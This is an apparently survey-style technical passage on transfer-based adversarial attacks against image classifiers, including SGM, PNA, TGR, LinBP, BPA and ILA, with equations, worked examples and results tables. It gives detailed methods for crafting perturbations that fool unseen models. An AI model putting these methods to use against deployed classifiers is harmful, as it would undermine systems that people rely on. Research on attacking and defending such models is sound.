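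Two experiments on Inception-v3 test the rule more directly. Wang, Mo and colleagues removed the gradient through one branch at a time, and transfer was best when they removed it from the three-layer branch, with a success rate of 35.34% on VGG19. They also tried applying γ only once, on the longest branch, instead of at every layer. PGD's success rate on VGG16 was 29.7% without decay, 28.9% with a single factor and 45.4% with a factor at every layer. So reducing the longest branch slightly isn't enough. Most of the gain depends on either reducing it more or also reducing the two-layer branch, but the experiment doesn't show which.

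The same method works for networks designed by automated search, such as P-DARTS, whose paths vary in length. Wang, Mo and colleagues applied γ at every ReLU in P-DARTS and tested it with MaskBlock, an attack that masks parts of the image. The success rate on VGG19 rose from 22.64% to 31.94%.

### Results from 35 attacks

Wang, Mo and colleagues combined SGM with 35 attacks, four of them specific to transformers. They used six source models (ResNet-50, DenseNet-201, ViT-B, Mixer-B, Inception-v3 and P-DARTS) and ten target models. Every attack used 5,000 ImageNet photographs that all the source models classified correctly, with a budget of 16/255, ten steps of size 2/255 and γ = 0.6.

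The table shows success rates in per cent before and after adding SGM to PGD and to the image-transforming attack SIA. ConViT-B and TNT-S are transformers, and the other targets are convolutional networks.

| Source model | Attack | VGG16 | SENet-154 | Inception-v4 | ConViT-B | TNT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | PGD | 45.0 → 58.7 | 17.8 → 37.9 | 13.7 → 27.0 | 2.8 → 7.9 | 13.3 → 23.9 |
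| ResNet-50 | SIA | 90.9 → 95.9 | 57.2 → 72.4 | 42.4 → 53.1 | 6.6 → 12.4 | 29.2 → 43.5 |
| ViT-B | PGD | 16.3 → 21.0 | 7.6 → 10.7 | 7.6 → 9.1 | 17.1 → 22.7 | 26.0 → 32.6 |
| ViT-B | SIA | 47.4 → 56.7 | 36.1 → 47.0 | 27.9 → 34.1 | 51.2 → 61.3 | 68.4 → 78.1 |
| Inception-v3 | PGD | 29.7 → 45.4 | 11.8 → 20.1 | 29.6 → 44.9 | 2.1 → 3.6 | 10.0 → 17.2 |
| Inception-v3 | SIA | 44.9 → 80.6 | 14.5 → 43.9 | 38.3 → 74.3 | 1.9 → 7.1 | 11.6 → 33.5 |

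SGM helps in every cell, and the gains are largest from Inception-v3, the only source model here without skip connections. Changing the backward pass does not always help, since MUP, a rival method that masks unimportant parameters, lowered PGD's success rate on VGG16 from 29.7% to 21.6% when Inception-v3 was the source.

The gain SGM gives PGD from ResNet-50 to SENet-154 is probably higher than is typical. Without SGM, PI, another attack in the study, does about as well as PGD, at 18.2%, but with SGM it reaches only 29.5%. The benefit for simple attacks on this pair may be closer to 11 points than 20.

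SGM also leaves most of the transfer gap between architectures. Even with SGM, PGD examples made on either convolutional source fool ConViT-B less than 8% of the time, although SGM nearly triples the success rate from ResNet-50. Wang, Mo and colleagues report that attacks generally succeed more often on targets that resemble the source. They also report gains from SGM on language models, which are built from transformer blocks too.

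### The smaller gain from ViT-B

With PGD, SGM adds 4.7 points on VGG16 when the source is ViT-B, compared with 15.7 when it is Inception-v3. The mismatch between transformers and convolutional networks explains some of the smaller gain, because PGD from ViT-B starts from a low success rate on VGG16. But it can't be the whole reason, since the gains on ConViT-B and TNT-S, which are also transformers, are only 5.7 and 6.6 points.

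SGM's gain also depends on the base attack. With ViT-B as the source model, adding SGM to SIA improves transfer by 6 to 11 points on all five targets in the table. SGM helps little when the base perturbation hardly transfers, and SIA transfers from ViT-B far better than PGD does.

The choice of γ probably weakened ViT-B's results too. The main experiments use a compromise value of 0.6, which is about the best for Inception-v3, but ViT-B, like ResNet-50, does better with stronger decay. Wang, Mo and colleagues suggest that Inception-v3 needs a higher γ because strong decay could make the gradient vanish along its paths. But a uniformly smaller gradient would not change a sign step, so the problem is more likely that the longer branches lose too much influence relative to the short ones.

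Finally, SGM uses one γ for both the attention modules and the MLPs. In a further experiment on ViT-B, Wang, Mo and colleagues gave each kind of module its own decay factor and tried values from 0.1 to 1.0 for both. Decaying only the MLP gradient did not improve transfer. Decaying the attention gradient did, but removing nearly all of it made the attack worse than one without SGM. Decaying both gave the best results, and the best factor for the MLPs hardly depended on the factor for attention, so an attacker can tune them one at a time.

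### Changing the attention gradient

Two earlier attacks were designed to treat attention separately. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced Pay No Attention (PNA), which removes only part of the gradient through each attention module.

An attention module contains several heads that work in parallel. If the rows of Z are the tokens, a head computes a matrix of values $U = ZW_V$ and a matrix of attention weights

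$$S = \operatorname{softmax}\big(ZW_Q(ZW_K)^T/\sqrt{D}\big)$$

where $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned and D is the length of the head's vectors. Each row of S adds up to 1 and determines how much one token takes from each of the others. The head's output is SU, a set of weighted averages of the values. By the product rule, a small change to the tokens alters the output in two ways:

$$d(SU) = S\,dU + (dS)\,U$$

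PNA keeps the first term and sets the second to zero, treating the attention weights as constants in the backward pass. The forward pass is unchanged.

For example, suppose a token's attention weights on two values, 2 and 5, are 0.7 and 0.3, so its output is 2.9. A perturbation could raise the output to 3.2 by increasing the second value to 6, or by shifting the weights to 0.6 and 0.4. The PNA gradient accounts only for the first change, so the attack must work by changing the features and can't exploit how this particular model distributes its attention.

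This also explains why PNA can discard the gradient through the attention weights completely, while SGM does badly when γ for attention is very low. PNA keeps the gradient through the values, but SGM reduces it along with the gradient through the weights, so strong decay removes almost everything that one token's features contribute to another's.

Wei and colleagues divided the 12 attention modules of the vision transformer ViT-B/16 into three groups of four and tried all eight combinations of keeping and removing the attention-weight gradient. They used ten-step BIM on 2,000 images with a perturbation budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale. The more of this gradient they kept, the less often the attack succeeded on other models. Removing it from all 12 modules raised the average success rate on other transformers from 29.9% to 42.5%, although a table in the same paper lists the starting rate as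 27.0%. On ordinary convolutional networks, the average rose from 10.6% to 18.8%.

The complete attack adds two components to PNA. PatchOut applies the perturbation to only 130 randomly chosen patches out of 196 at each step, and an extra term in the loss rewards perturbations with a large Euclidean length. With all three components, the attack reached 59.2% on transformers, so a large part of its success does not come from PNA.

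*Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers with Token Gradient Regularization* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) proposed a different edit, TGR, based on the idea that very large or very small gradients at individual tokens reflect quirks of the source model. For each channel in an MLP, and in the layer that computes the queries, keys and values (the products of Z with $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$), TGR zeroes the gradient at the two tokens where it is most extreme. For the attention weights, it zeroes the rows and columns of the gradient that contain the extreme entries. It also multiplies the gradient by 0.25 at the attention weights and the MLPs, and by 0.75 at the layer for queries, keys and values.

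TGR is partly a form of gradient decay because it shrinks gradients. The next table compares how much each method scales the gradient along the three routes through a transformer's residual modules. The TGR figures are derived from its scaling factors and don't include the effect of zeroing.

| Method | Through the attention weights | Through the values | Through the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGM | γ | γ | γ |
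| PNA | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| TGR | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

TGR weakens the attention-weight route most, as PNA does, but also weakens the MLP route, as SGM does. When Zhang and colleagues applied TGR to one component at a time, the attention weights gave the largest improvement and the MLPs the smallest, which matches the experiment on separate decay factors. Zeroing tokens also helped separately, since success rose when they zeroed one token at each extreme instead of none, but it fell when they zeroed more than three.

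Zhang and colleagues argue that TGR works by reducing gradient variance inside the network. With momentum alone, average variance in ViT-B/16 grew from 7.5 in the deepest blocks to 70.9 in the shallowest, while with TGR it grew from 1.7 to 6.6. These figures only weakly support that explanation, because multiplying a gradient by 0.25 cuts its variance by a factor of 16 even if its direction becomes no more useful.

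### SGM against PNA and TGR

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on four transformer source models. They ran every attack with momentum for ten steps on 1,000 images, with a maximum perturbation of 16 on the 0–255 scale. Each cell below gives the average success rate, in per cent, on the seven other transformers, followed by the average on four ordinary convolutional networks.

| Source model | Momentum only | SGM | PNA | TGR |
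|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 49.9 / 29.0 | 58.9 / 27.8 | 62.8 / 38.8 | 69.8 / 42.7 |
| PiT-B | 36.7 / 32.0 | 61.6 / 44.1 | 63.9 / 54.6 | 78.7 / 68.0 |
| CaiT-S/24 | 70.1 / 43.7 | 81.5 / 46.4 | 79.2 / 52.1 | 84.8 / 54.0 |
| Visformer-S | 42.5 / 40.8 | 37.3 / 37.4 | 54.9 / 52.1 | 62.7 / 62.2 |

TGR has the highest average in every case. SGM is much less consistent. With PiT-B as the source, it adds 25 points on other transformers, but with Visformer-S it does worse than momentum alone. Visformer-S replaces some standard transformer components with convolutions and batch normalisation, which may be why a decay meant for ordinary transformer blocks works poorly on it. With ViT-B/16 as the source, SGM improves transfer to transformers but slightly reduces transfer to convolutional networks.

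Wei and colleagues found a similar split. Averaged over the same four source models, SGM did better than momentum on transformers (52.3% against 49.1%) but worse on ordinary convolutional networks (31.7% against 35.6%). Plain BIM did far worse than SGM on both, at 26.2% and 14.2%. SGM's gain over BIM here is much larger than the gain Wang, Mo and colleagues found from ViT-B with PGD.

Both comparisons come from papers that propose a rival method, and neither describes tuning γ for each source model. They are therefore better evidence that SGM needs careful tuning on transformers than that it performs poorly there even when well tuned. PNA and TGR have a practical advantage because their fixed settings worked on all four source models.

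Absolute success rates depend heavily on the setup. Adversarial examples made with TGR on ViT-B/16 fooled ConViT-B 85.4% of the time in experiments by Zhang and colleagues, but those made on ViT-B fooled it only 26.7% of the time in experiments by Wang, Mo and colleagues. Both groups used the same budget and number of steps, so they were probably using different versions of the models. Only comparisons within a single study are very informative here.

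SGM can also be combined with these attacks. Wei and colleagues added it to their complete attack by decaying only the MLP gradient, with γ = 0.5, since PNA already deals with attention. The combination reached 63.5% on transformers and 52.3% on ordinary convolutional networks. Wang, Mo and colleagues added SGM to TGR with ViT-B as the source model. Success on VGG16 rose from 26.0% to 30.4%, but the gain was only 1.6 points on TNT-S and 0.6 on ConViT-B. Adding SGM to virtual dense connection (VDC), a transformer-specific attack from 2024, gained 4.0 points on VGG16, 4.1 on TNT-S and 2.2 on ConViT-B. SGM adds little to TGR on transformers, as one would expect if TGR's scaling already has much of the same effect.

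## Backpropagating past activation functions

SGM changes how much gradient passes through each module, but an inactive ReLU inside the module still blocks any gradient that reaches it. Linear backpropagation (LinBP) lets that gradient through in the later layers of the source model. Guo, Li and Chen developed LinBP while testing Goodfellow and colleagues' suggestion that adversarial examples transfer because networks behave much like linear models (*Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, 2020).

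### A more linear source model

Guo and colleagues first changed the network itself, deleting every ReLU in the last two blocks of a VGG-19 with batch normalisation. The original network classified 93.34% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. They then fine-tuned the modified network and attacked it at different points during fine-tuning. The next table gives success rates, in per cent, against a wide ResNet, with a perturbation budget of 0.03 on the 0–1 scale (about 8 on the 0–255 scale).

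| Gradient computed with | FGSM | I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Original VGG-19 | 39.5 | 64.3 |
| ReLUs deleted, no fine-tuning | 28.7 | 76.7 |
| ReLUs deleted, best fine-tuning epoch | 55.4 | 91.4 |
| LinBP | 55.6 | 91.6 |

Transfer improved sharply with a little fine-tuning and peaked at around 80 epochs, just after a cut in the learning rate. It then declined, which Guo and colleagues attributed to overfitting. The fully fine-tuned network was still a better source than the original, and about as good as one trained from scratch without those ReLUs. But when they froze the lower layers during fine-tuning, transfer improved only briefly and ended up worse than with the original network.

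Deleting more ReLUs makes the source model more linear but also less accurate, and an inaccurate model's gradients are less similar to the target's. Fine-tuning restores the accuracy, but it takes extra training, and an attacker can't identify the best epoch without testing on the target.

LinBP avoids the loss of accuracy by using the intact network for the forward pass and ignoring the ReLUs only in the backward pass. Let h be the lower part of the network and let the upper part have weight matrices $W_k$ to $W_d$. The ordinary gradient is

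$$\nabla_x \ell = \frac{\partial h}{\partial x}\, W_k M_k W_{k+1} M_{k+1} \cdots W_d\, \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f}$$

Each mask $M_i$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every ReLU whose input was positive and a 0 for every other one. Read from right to left, the product follows the gradient from the loss down to the image. LinBP drops the masks in the upper part and keeps those in h:

$$\tilde{\nabla}_x \ell = \frac{\partial h}{\partial x}\, W_k W_{k+1} \cdots W_d\, \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f}$$

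Deleting the ReLUs from VGG-19 without fine-tuning gives a gradient with the same product of weights as LinBP's. For a given image, the two gradients differ mainly in the last factor, which for cross-entropy is the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot label, though VGG's pooling layers can also route the gradient differently. The rise from 76.7% to 91.6% therefore comes largely from starting the backward pass with sensible predictions.

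A tiny network shows what ReLU masks remove from the gradient. Suppose an image has two pixel values, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both equal to 1. One hidden unit receives $a = x_1 + x_2 = 2$ and the other receives $b = x_1 - 2x_2 = -1$. The loss is ReLU(a) + 4 ReLU(b), which is 2. Since b is negative, its mask is 0 and the ordinary gradient is (1, 1). LinBP restores the blocked component, 4 × (1, −2), and gets (5, −7), so it lowers $x_2$, while the ordinary attack raises it.

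With a budget of 0.5 and five steps of 0.1, the ordinary attack reaches (1.5, 1.5) and a loss of 3. LinBP doesn't raise the loss in the first three steps, but then b turns positive, and the attack ends at (1.5, 0.5) with a loss of 4. Ignoring a mask helps only if the perturbation can plausibly activate the masked unit. If b had started at −5, no perturbation within the budget could have done so, and LinBP would have taken the same steps and left the loss at 2.

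### Rescaling in residual blocks

Dropping the masks causes a further problem in residual networks. For a block with two weight matrices, the derivative is $1 + W_i M_i W_{i+1}$ with the mask and $1 + W_i W_{i+1}$ without it. In later layers most entries of $M_i$ can be 0, so removing the mask makes the residual module's gradient much larger while the skip connection's stays the same. SGM instead shrinks the residual module's gradient relative to the skip connection's.

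Guo and colleagues correct this by multiplying the module's gradient by a factor $c_i$, chosen so that the gradient keeps its original size:

$$\|c_i W_i W_{i+1}\| = \|W_i M_i W_{i+1}\| \quad\Rightarrow\quad c_i = \frac{\|W_i M_i W_{i+1}\|}{\|W_i W_{i+1}\|}$$

The block's derivative is then $1 + c_i W_i W_{i+1}$. If all units contribute independently and about equally, the norms grow with the square root of the number of units, so $c_i$ is about 0.5 when a quarter of the units are active.

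This scaling resembles SGM with γ = 0.5, but the attacker picks a single γ for every block, whereas the network's gradients determine $c_i$ separately for each one. $c_i$ only cancels the growth that LinBP has caused. If every unit in a block is active, $c_i$ is 1 and LinBP gives the ordinary gradient, but SGM still shrinks it.

LinBP depends heavily on this rescaling. Zhang, Benz and colleagues, in *Backpropagating Smoothly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, tested LinBP with and without it, using ResNet-50 as the source model and five ImageNet targets. At a budget of 0.05, the average success rate was 38.2% for I-FGSM, 45.8% for LinBP without rescaling and 73.4% for LinBP with rescaling. At 0.03, LinBP without rescaling did slightly worse than I-FGSM, at 31.0% against 32.0%. Their success rates on individual targets are all whole percentages, which suggests a test set of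 only about 100 images, but the effect of rescaling is far too large to be explained by the small sample.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Guo and colleagues compared LinBP with two earlier attacks on hidden layers, TAP and ILA. On CIFAR-10, with VGG-19 as the source and a perturbation budget of 0.03, the average success rate over five target models was 51.53% for I-FGSM, 73.54% for ILA, 73.93% for TAP and 78.38% for LinBP. The hardest target was a 272-layer PyramidNet trained with heavy data augmentation. I-FGSM fooled it 16.6% of the time and LinBP 41.3%, only slightly more than TAP's 40.0%.

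The ImageNet experiments used ResNet-50 as the source model and dropped the masks in its last eight blocks. I-FGSM ran for 300 steps of 1/255 on 5,000 photographs that every target model classified correctly. The table shows average success rates (%) over Inception-v3, DenseNet, MobileNet-v2, PNASNet and SENet.

| Attack | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 22.2 | 38.6 | 63.1 |
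| SGM | 32.0 | 52.1 | 81.4 |
| TAP | 33.8 | 64.1 | 94.1 |
| ILA | 41.0 | 67.8 | 93.2 |
| LinBP | 46.2 | 75.5 | 96.9 |
| LinBP + SGM (γ = 0.5) | 52.0 | 78.9 | 97.6 |
| LinBP + ILA | 54.2 | 83.6 | 98.5 |
| LinBP + ILA + SGM | 57.6 | 84.7 | 98.7 |

LinBP beats SGM by 14 points at the smallest budget, even though Guo and colleagues gave SGM the best of nine decay factors. To combine the two methods, they multiply the module's gradient by both $\gamma$ and $c_i$, so the block's derivative becomes $1 + \gamma c_i W_i W_{i+1}$. At a budget of 0.03, SGM adds 9.9 points to I-FGSM and 5.8 points to LinBP, so LinBP already provides some, but less than half, of SGM's benefit.

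As with SGM, most of the gain appears over many steps. With FGSM on ImageNet and a budget of 0.03, LinBP only raised the average from 26.2% to 28.6%, while SGM lowered it to 23.7%.

LinBP is less reliable with Inception-v3 as the source model. At a budget of 16/255, it raised PGD's average success rate from 44.1% to 87.3%, compared with 79.0% for ILA. At 4/255, it averaged 19.9%, below ILA's 23.0%, and its success rate on Inception-v3 itself was 96.28%, compared with 99.96% for PGD. This fits the two-unit example, because a small budget can activate fewer inactive units.

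LinBP failed more severely on targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong label, when the source model was Inception-v3. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, it produced the chosen label on the source model itself only 4.3% of the time, compared with 99.98% for PGD, and neither attack transferred usefully. From ResNet-50, however, LinBP produced the chosen label on the source 99.2% of the time and raised the average success rate on other networks from 0.2% to 6.7%.

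### Smooth derivatives

An attacker using LinBP must also choose where to start dropping the masks, and a bad choice can ruin the attack. *Transferable Adversarial Attack based on Integrated Gradients* (2022) reports that LinBP is sensitive to this choice, based on tests of all 16 possible positions in an ImageNet VGG-19. Zhang, Benz and colleagues found the same on VGG-19 and compared LinBP with an alternative they call ConBP.

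ConBP replaces the derivative of ReLU with $1/(1+e^{-\beta z})$, the derivative of softplus, a smooth curve that approximates ReLU. Here z is the unit's input. A very large β brings back the ReLU mask, and a β near 0 gives the same constant for every unit, as in LinBP. The next table gives average percentage success rates over six other networks, with β = 0.5. Unmodified I-FGSM averaged 37.7%.

| ReLUs changed, counting from the output | LinBP | ConBP |
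|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.5 | 37.0 |
| 3 | 46.7 | 41.6 |
| 7 | 43.0 | 45.8 |
| 9 | 23.7 | 46.3 |
| 15 | 17.5 | 54.6 |

LinBP works best when applied to three ReLUs, and its performance drops sharply at nine. At 15, it fools even the source model only 66% of the time. ConBP works best at 15 and still fools the source model every time. On ResNet-50 with a perturbation budget of 0.05, ConBP also had a higher success rate than LinBP, 82.4% compared with 73.4%, when both used rescaling.

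Zhang and colleagues conclude that LinBP helps because its derivative is continuous, unlike ReLU's, which jumps from 0 to 1. Their results show that the backward pass needn't be linear, but don't isolate the effect of continuity. Softplus also passes gradient through inactive units, and passes more of it the closer the unit's input is to zero.

In *Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability*, Wang, Tong and He (2023) ran an experiment that counts against continuity as the explanation. They replaced randomly chosen zeros in the ReLU derivative with ones, using ResNet-50 as the source model. Success on Inception-v3 rose from 26.4% to 31.9% when they replaced half of the zeros and to 32.0% when they replaced them all. Replacing half gave nearly the whole gain, even though the resulting derivative switches at random between 0 and 1 and so is neither continuous nor linear.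 Like LinBP and ConBP, it lets gradient pass through inactive units.

### The Backward Propagation Attack

Wang, Tong and He argue that ReLU and pooling layers discard gradient that the attack needs. Their Backward Propagation Attack (BPA) changes the derivatives of both. For ReLU, it substitutes the derivative of SiLU, another smooth function:

$$\sigma(z)\,\big(1 + z(1 - \sigma(z))\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

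The next table compares the derivatives at four inputs.

| Input to the unit | ReLU | LinBP | ConBP (β = 0.5) | BPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | 1 | 0.08 | −0.03 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| −0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 1.09 |

BPA restores much less gradient than LinBP and concentrates it on units whose inputs are just below zero. For inputs below about −1.3, the derivative it uses is slightly negative. In the two-unit example, ConBP takes the same first step as LinBP when b is −1 and the same first step as the ordinary attack when b is −5. Both are the better direction for that value of b. BPA takes the same step as the ordinary attack in both cases, because at −1 it restores too little of the blocked component to change any sign in the gradient.

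Max-pooling shrinks a feature map by keeping only the largest value in each small window. The ordinary backward pass sends the whole gradient to that value, so in a window of four, three positions get nothing. BPA shares the gradient out with a softmax:

$$\text{share of } z_j = \frac{e^{t z_j}}{\sum_{v} e^{t v}}$$

The sum runs over the values v in the window, and the temperature coefficient t controls how evenly BPA divides the gradient among them. With values of 1.0, 0.9, 0.2 and 0 and t = 10, the largest gets 73% of the gradient and the second largest gets 27%. Giving the second largest a share makes sense for an attack because a slight change to the image could make it the largest. Setting t to 0 divides the gradient equally. This was the weakest version of BPA, but it still beat the unmodified momentum attack. Wang, Tong and He used t = 10 for ResNet-50 and t = 1 for VGG-19.

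The BPA experiments used ten-step PGD with ResNet-50 as the surrogate model and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The averages below are percentages across nine target models, three of them adversarially trained.

| Backward pass | Average success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.6 |
| SGM (γ = 0.5) | 26.3 |
| LinBP | 29.3 |
| BPA, ReLU only | 31.0 |
| BPA, max-pooling only | 21.7 |
| BPA, both | 37.1 |
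| BPA + SGM | 44.5 |

BPA beats LinBP by 7.8 points, but its ReLU derivative accounts for only 1.7 of them. The rest comes from changing the gradient of a single max-pooling layer near the input, which LinBP does not modify. So on this source model, the exact shape of the ReLU derivative matters less than the dispute over it might suggest.

The gap between LinBP and BPA is wider on VGG-19, which has five max-pooling layers. LinBP raised PGD's average from 14.1% to 15.0%, while BPA reached 29.3%. Wang, Tong and He don't report trying different starting positions for LinBP on VGG-19, so they may have used a poor one.

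The evidence that losing gradient is itself the problem is mixed. When Wang, Tong and He randomly blocked half of the gradient between two stages of ResNet-50, the success rate on Inception-v3 fell only from 26.4% to 24.9%. Restoring gradient also doesn't always help. Replacing 30% of the zeros in the max-pooling derivative with ones left PGD's average across nine targets unchanged at 17.6%, while using the softmax raised it to 21.7%. These results suggest that where the gradient is restored matters more than how much is restored.

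They also report that BPA's gradient is more relevant to the loss than the ordinary one, scoring 240.5 against 149.2. The score is the rise in loss after a step along the gradient, divided by a step-size coefficient. But the step's length is proportional to the gradient's, so a longer gradient can score higher without having a better direction. For a very short step of fixed length, no direction raises the loss more than that of the ordinary gradient.

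In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues compared these methods under a perturbation budget of 16/255, with ResNet-50 as the source and momentum as the base attack. The average success rate over eight networks (including the source) and five defences was 38.3% for momentum alone, 46.5% for SGM, 46.6% for LinBP and 66.5% for BPA. LinBP raised success on VGG-16 from 57.9% to 87.7%, but on the transformer PiT only from 22.5% to 22.7%. BPA reached 50.2% on PiT, although it lowered success on the source model from 99.9% to 96.2%. An independent comparison would be useful, because the benchmark and the BPA paper have the same first author and BPA's lead over LinBP is much larger in the benchmark than in the original paper.

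BPA is of little use when the source model is a transformer. A standard vision transformer has no max-pooling and uses a smooth activation function instead of ReLU, so it has no hard masks for BPA to soften. Wang, Tong and He acknowledge this limit and suggest modifying the derivative of the softmax in the attention modules instead. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) likewise groups BPA with methods for convolutional networks.

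### Convergence of LinBP

LinBP can also attack the source model faster than ordinary backpropagation does. Li, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical View of Linear Backpropagation and Its Convergence*, proved this for a simple network with one hidden layer of n ReLUs and random Gaussian weights. They assume that an ideal adversarial example x* exists, and the attack minimises the squared distance between the network's output at x and its output at x*. If Θ is the angle between x and x*, the expected gradient of LinBP is

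$$\frac{n}{2}(x - x^*)$$

and the expected ordinary gradient is

$$\frac{n}{2}(x - x^*) + \frac{n}{2\pi}\Big(\Theta x^* - \frac{\|x^*\|}{\|x\|}\sin\Theta\; x\Big)$$

A step against LinBP's gradient therefore moves directly toward x* on average, while the extra term in the ordinary gradient pushes the step off that path. Li and colleagues conclude that, with a small enough step size, LinBP's expected distance from x* is no greater than the ordinary attack's after the same number of steps.

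In a simulation, LinBP's gradients were also about 1.6 times as long as ordinary gradients, but LinBP still converged faster after Li and colleagues normalised the lengths. They then attacked trained CIFAR-10 networks directly. Five steps of I-FGSM with a budget of 0.05 fooled VGG-16 71.4% of the time with ordinary gradients and 97.8% with LinBP. For ResNet-50, the figures were 67.0% and 90.2%. With 500 steps, both methods always succeeded.

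The theorem probably doesn't explain these gains. It allows x and x* to be far apart, but a real adversarial example stays close to its original. When Θ is small, the main term shrinks with Θ and the extra term roughly with Θ². If the perturbation is a tenth as long as the image, the extra term is at most about 3% of the main one, so the two expected gradients are nearly identical. The theorem also assumes random weights, and trained weights aren't random. The two-unit example suggests a simpler reason for the faster attack: LinBP can move the input towards activating units that are still closed.

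The theorem also concerns a single network, so it can't show that LinBP's examples will fool another one. In the experiments, LinBP fooled the CIFAR-10 source models in fewer steps than the ordinary attack, and its examples also transfer better. This complicates the idea that attacks transfer poorly because they fit the source model too well.

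## The Intermediate Level Attack and the choice of layer

The Intermediate Level Attack (ILA) changes what the attack maximises, without changing backpropagation. The attacker takes an adversarial example made by another attack, measures how it changed the output of one hidden layer of the source model, and computes a new example that changes that output further in roughly the same direction. Huang and colleagues reasoned that the first attack's direction is useful, because it transfers far better than random noise, but is probably not the best direction for fooling other networks. They therefore let the new example depart from it somewhat in return for a larger change.

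### Two stages

The attacker picks a hidden layer, which splits the source model into a lower network h and an upper network g, and then works as follows:

1. Run a baseline attack such as I-FGSM on the image x, usually for ten steps, to get an adversarial example $x_{base}$.
2. Compute its feature perturbation, $v = h(x_{base}) - h(x)$. This is the directional guide, which stays fixed from now on.
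3. Return to the clean image and take ten more sign steps. Each step tries to raise the dot product of v with the current feature perturbation, and the usual clipping keeps the image within the budget.

Starting from $x_0 = x$, the second run uses the update

$$x_{t+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\Big(\nabla_{x_t}\, v^T\big(h(x_t) - h(x)\big)\Big)\Big\}$$

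Dividing the dot product by the length of v gives the scalar projection, which is how far the features have moved along the guide. The length of v is constant, so maximising either quantity gives the same attack. Huang and colleagues write the objective as a loss to minimise, the projection loss (ILAP):

$$L_{ILAP} = -v^T\big(h(x_t) - h(x)\big)$$

The clean features h(x) are constant too, so the gradient of the dot product is

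$$J_h(x_t)^T v$$

where $J_h$ is the Jacobian of the lower network, a matrix holding the derivative of every feature with respect to every pixel value. For an ordinary attack, the chain rule gives

$$J_h(x_t)^T\, \nabla_z \ell(g(z), y), \qquad z = h(x_t)$$

The two gradients differ only in the vector passed back into the lower network. The upper network produces a new vector at every step of an ordinary attack, but ILA always uses v. The upper network, its ReLU masks and the correct label therefore affect the second run only through the guide. LinBP makes the upper network linear in the backward pass, while ILA replaces it with one fixed linear function.

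### Size and alignment

The dot product equals the length of v times the length of the feature perturbation times the cosine of the angle between them. A long perturbation can therefore have a larger dot product than a shorter, better-aligned one. Suppose the chosen layer has only two features and the guide is v = (2, 1).

| Feature perturbation | Length | Cosine with v | Dot product with v |
|---|---|---|---|
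| (2, 1), the guide itself | 2.24 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| (2.2, 0.9) | 2.38 | 0.997 | 5.3 |
| (4, −1) | 4.12 | 0.76 | 7.0 |

The perturbation (4, −1) scores highest, even though it points 41 degrees away from the guide and lowers a feature that the baseline attack raised. The perturbation (2.2, 0.9) is only 4 degrees away from the guide but scores 5.3.

Whether the extra length makes up for the change of direction depends on the upper network, which is not part of the objective. If the loss rises by 3 for each unit of the first feature and by 1 for each unit of the second, (4, −1) raises it by 11 and the guide raises it by 7. If the two slopes are swapped, (4, −1) raises the loss by only 1, compared with 5 for the guide. The dot product would be a reliable score if v pointed along the gradient of the loss at the chosen layer. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability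 via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, treat v as an approximation to that gradient at the clean image, but this holds only if the baseline attack moved the features in that direction. They also find that deviating from v weakens the attack, even when the cosine with v is about 0.9.

The attacker can enlarge the feature perturbation without exceeding the pixel limit because that limit does not fix how far the features move. Take a filter that computes the difference between two neighbouring pixels. Its output stays the same if both pixels rise by ε but changes by 2ε if one rises and the other falls by ε, although the two perturbations are equally large in pixel space. The lower network combines many such filters, so the choice of signs strongly affects how far the features move. I-FGSM chooses signs to raise the cross-entropy loss rather than to maximize movement in the middle of the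 network, so a second attack can usually move those features further.

Transfer depends on both the size and the direction of the feature perturbation. In *An Intermediate-level Attack Framework on The Basis of Linear Regression*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2022) attacked ten ImageNet networks with adversarial examples made on ResNet-50, using a budget of 8/255. I-FGSM succeeded 27.5% of the time on average and ILA 60.0%. A closely related attack with a refined guide reached 63.4%, but fell to 25.7% when they normalised the feature perturbation so that only its direction counted. They also tried random guides, which produced longer feature perturbations than I-FGSM (averaging up to 2,078, compared with 1,921) but succeeded at most 21.3% of the time.

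### The flexible loss

Huang and colleagues also proposed a flexible loss (ILAF), which scores size and alignment separately. Writing Δ for the current feature perturbation, the attacker maximises

$$\lambda\,\frac{\|\Delta\|}{\|v\|} + \frac{\Delta^T v}{\|\Delta\|\,\|v\|}$$

The weight λ (α in the paper) sets how much size counts. The second term should be the cosine, as in the conference version. The later, corrected version has the length of Δ twice in the denominator. This looks like a misprint, because the term would then penalise size as well as misalignment. In the example above, (2.2, 0.9) scores higher when λ is below about 0.3, and (4, −1) scores higher when λ is above that.

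Because the flexible loss adds its two terms, a large weight λ can favor feature perturbations unrelated to the guide v. With λ = 3, a perturbation at right angles to v and 1.5 times as long scores 4.5, while v itself scores only 4. The dot product avoids this because any perturbation at right angles to v scores zero, however long it is.

The flexible loss also has no gradient at the clean image, because the feature perturbation there is zero and has no direction. The dot product does have a gradient there, $J_h(x)^T v$. The original version of ILA, in *Intermediate Level Adversarial Attack for Enhanced Transferability* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2018), used the flexible loss but started its second run at $x_{base}$, which avoided this problem.

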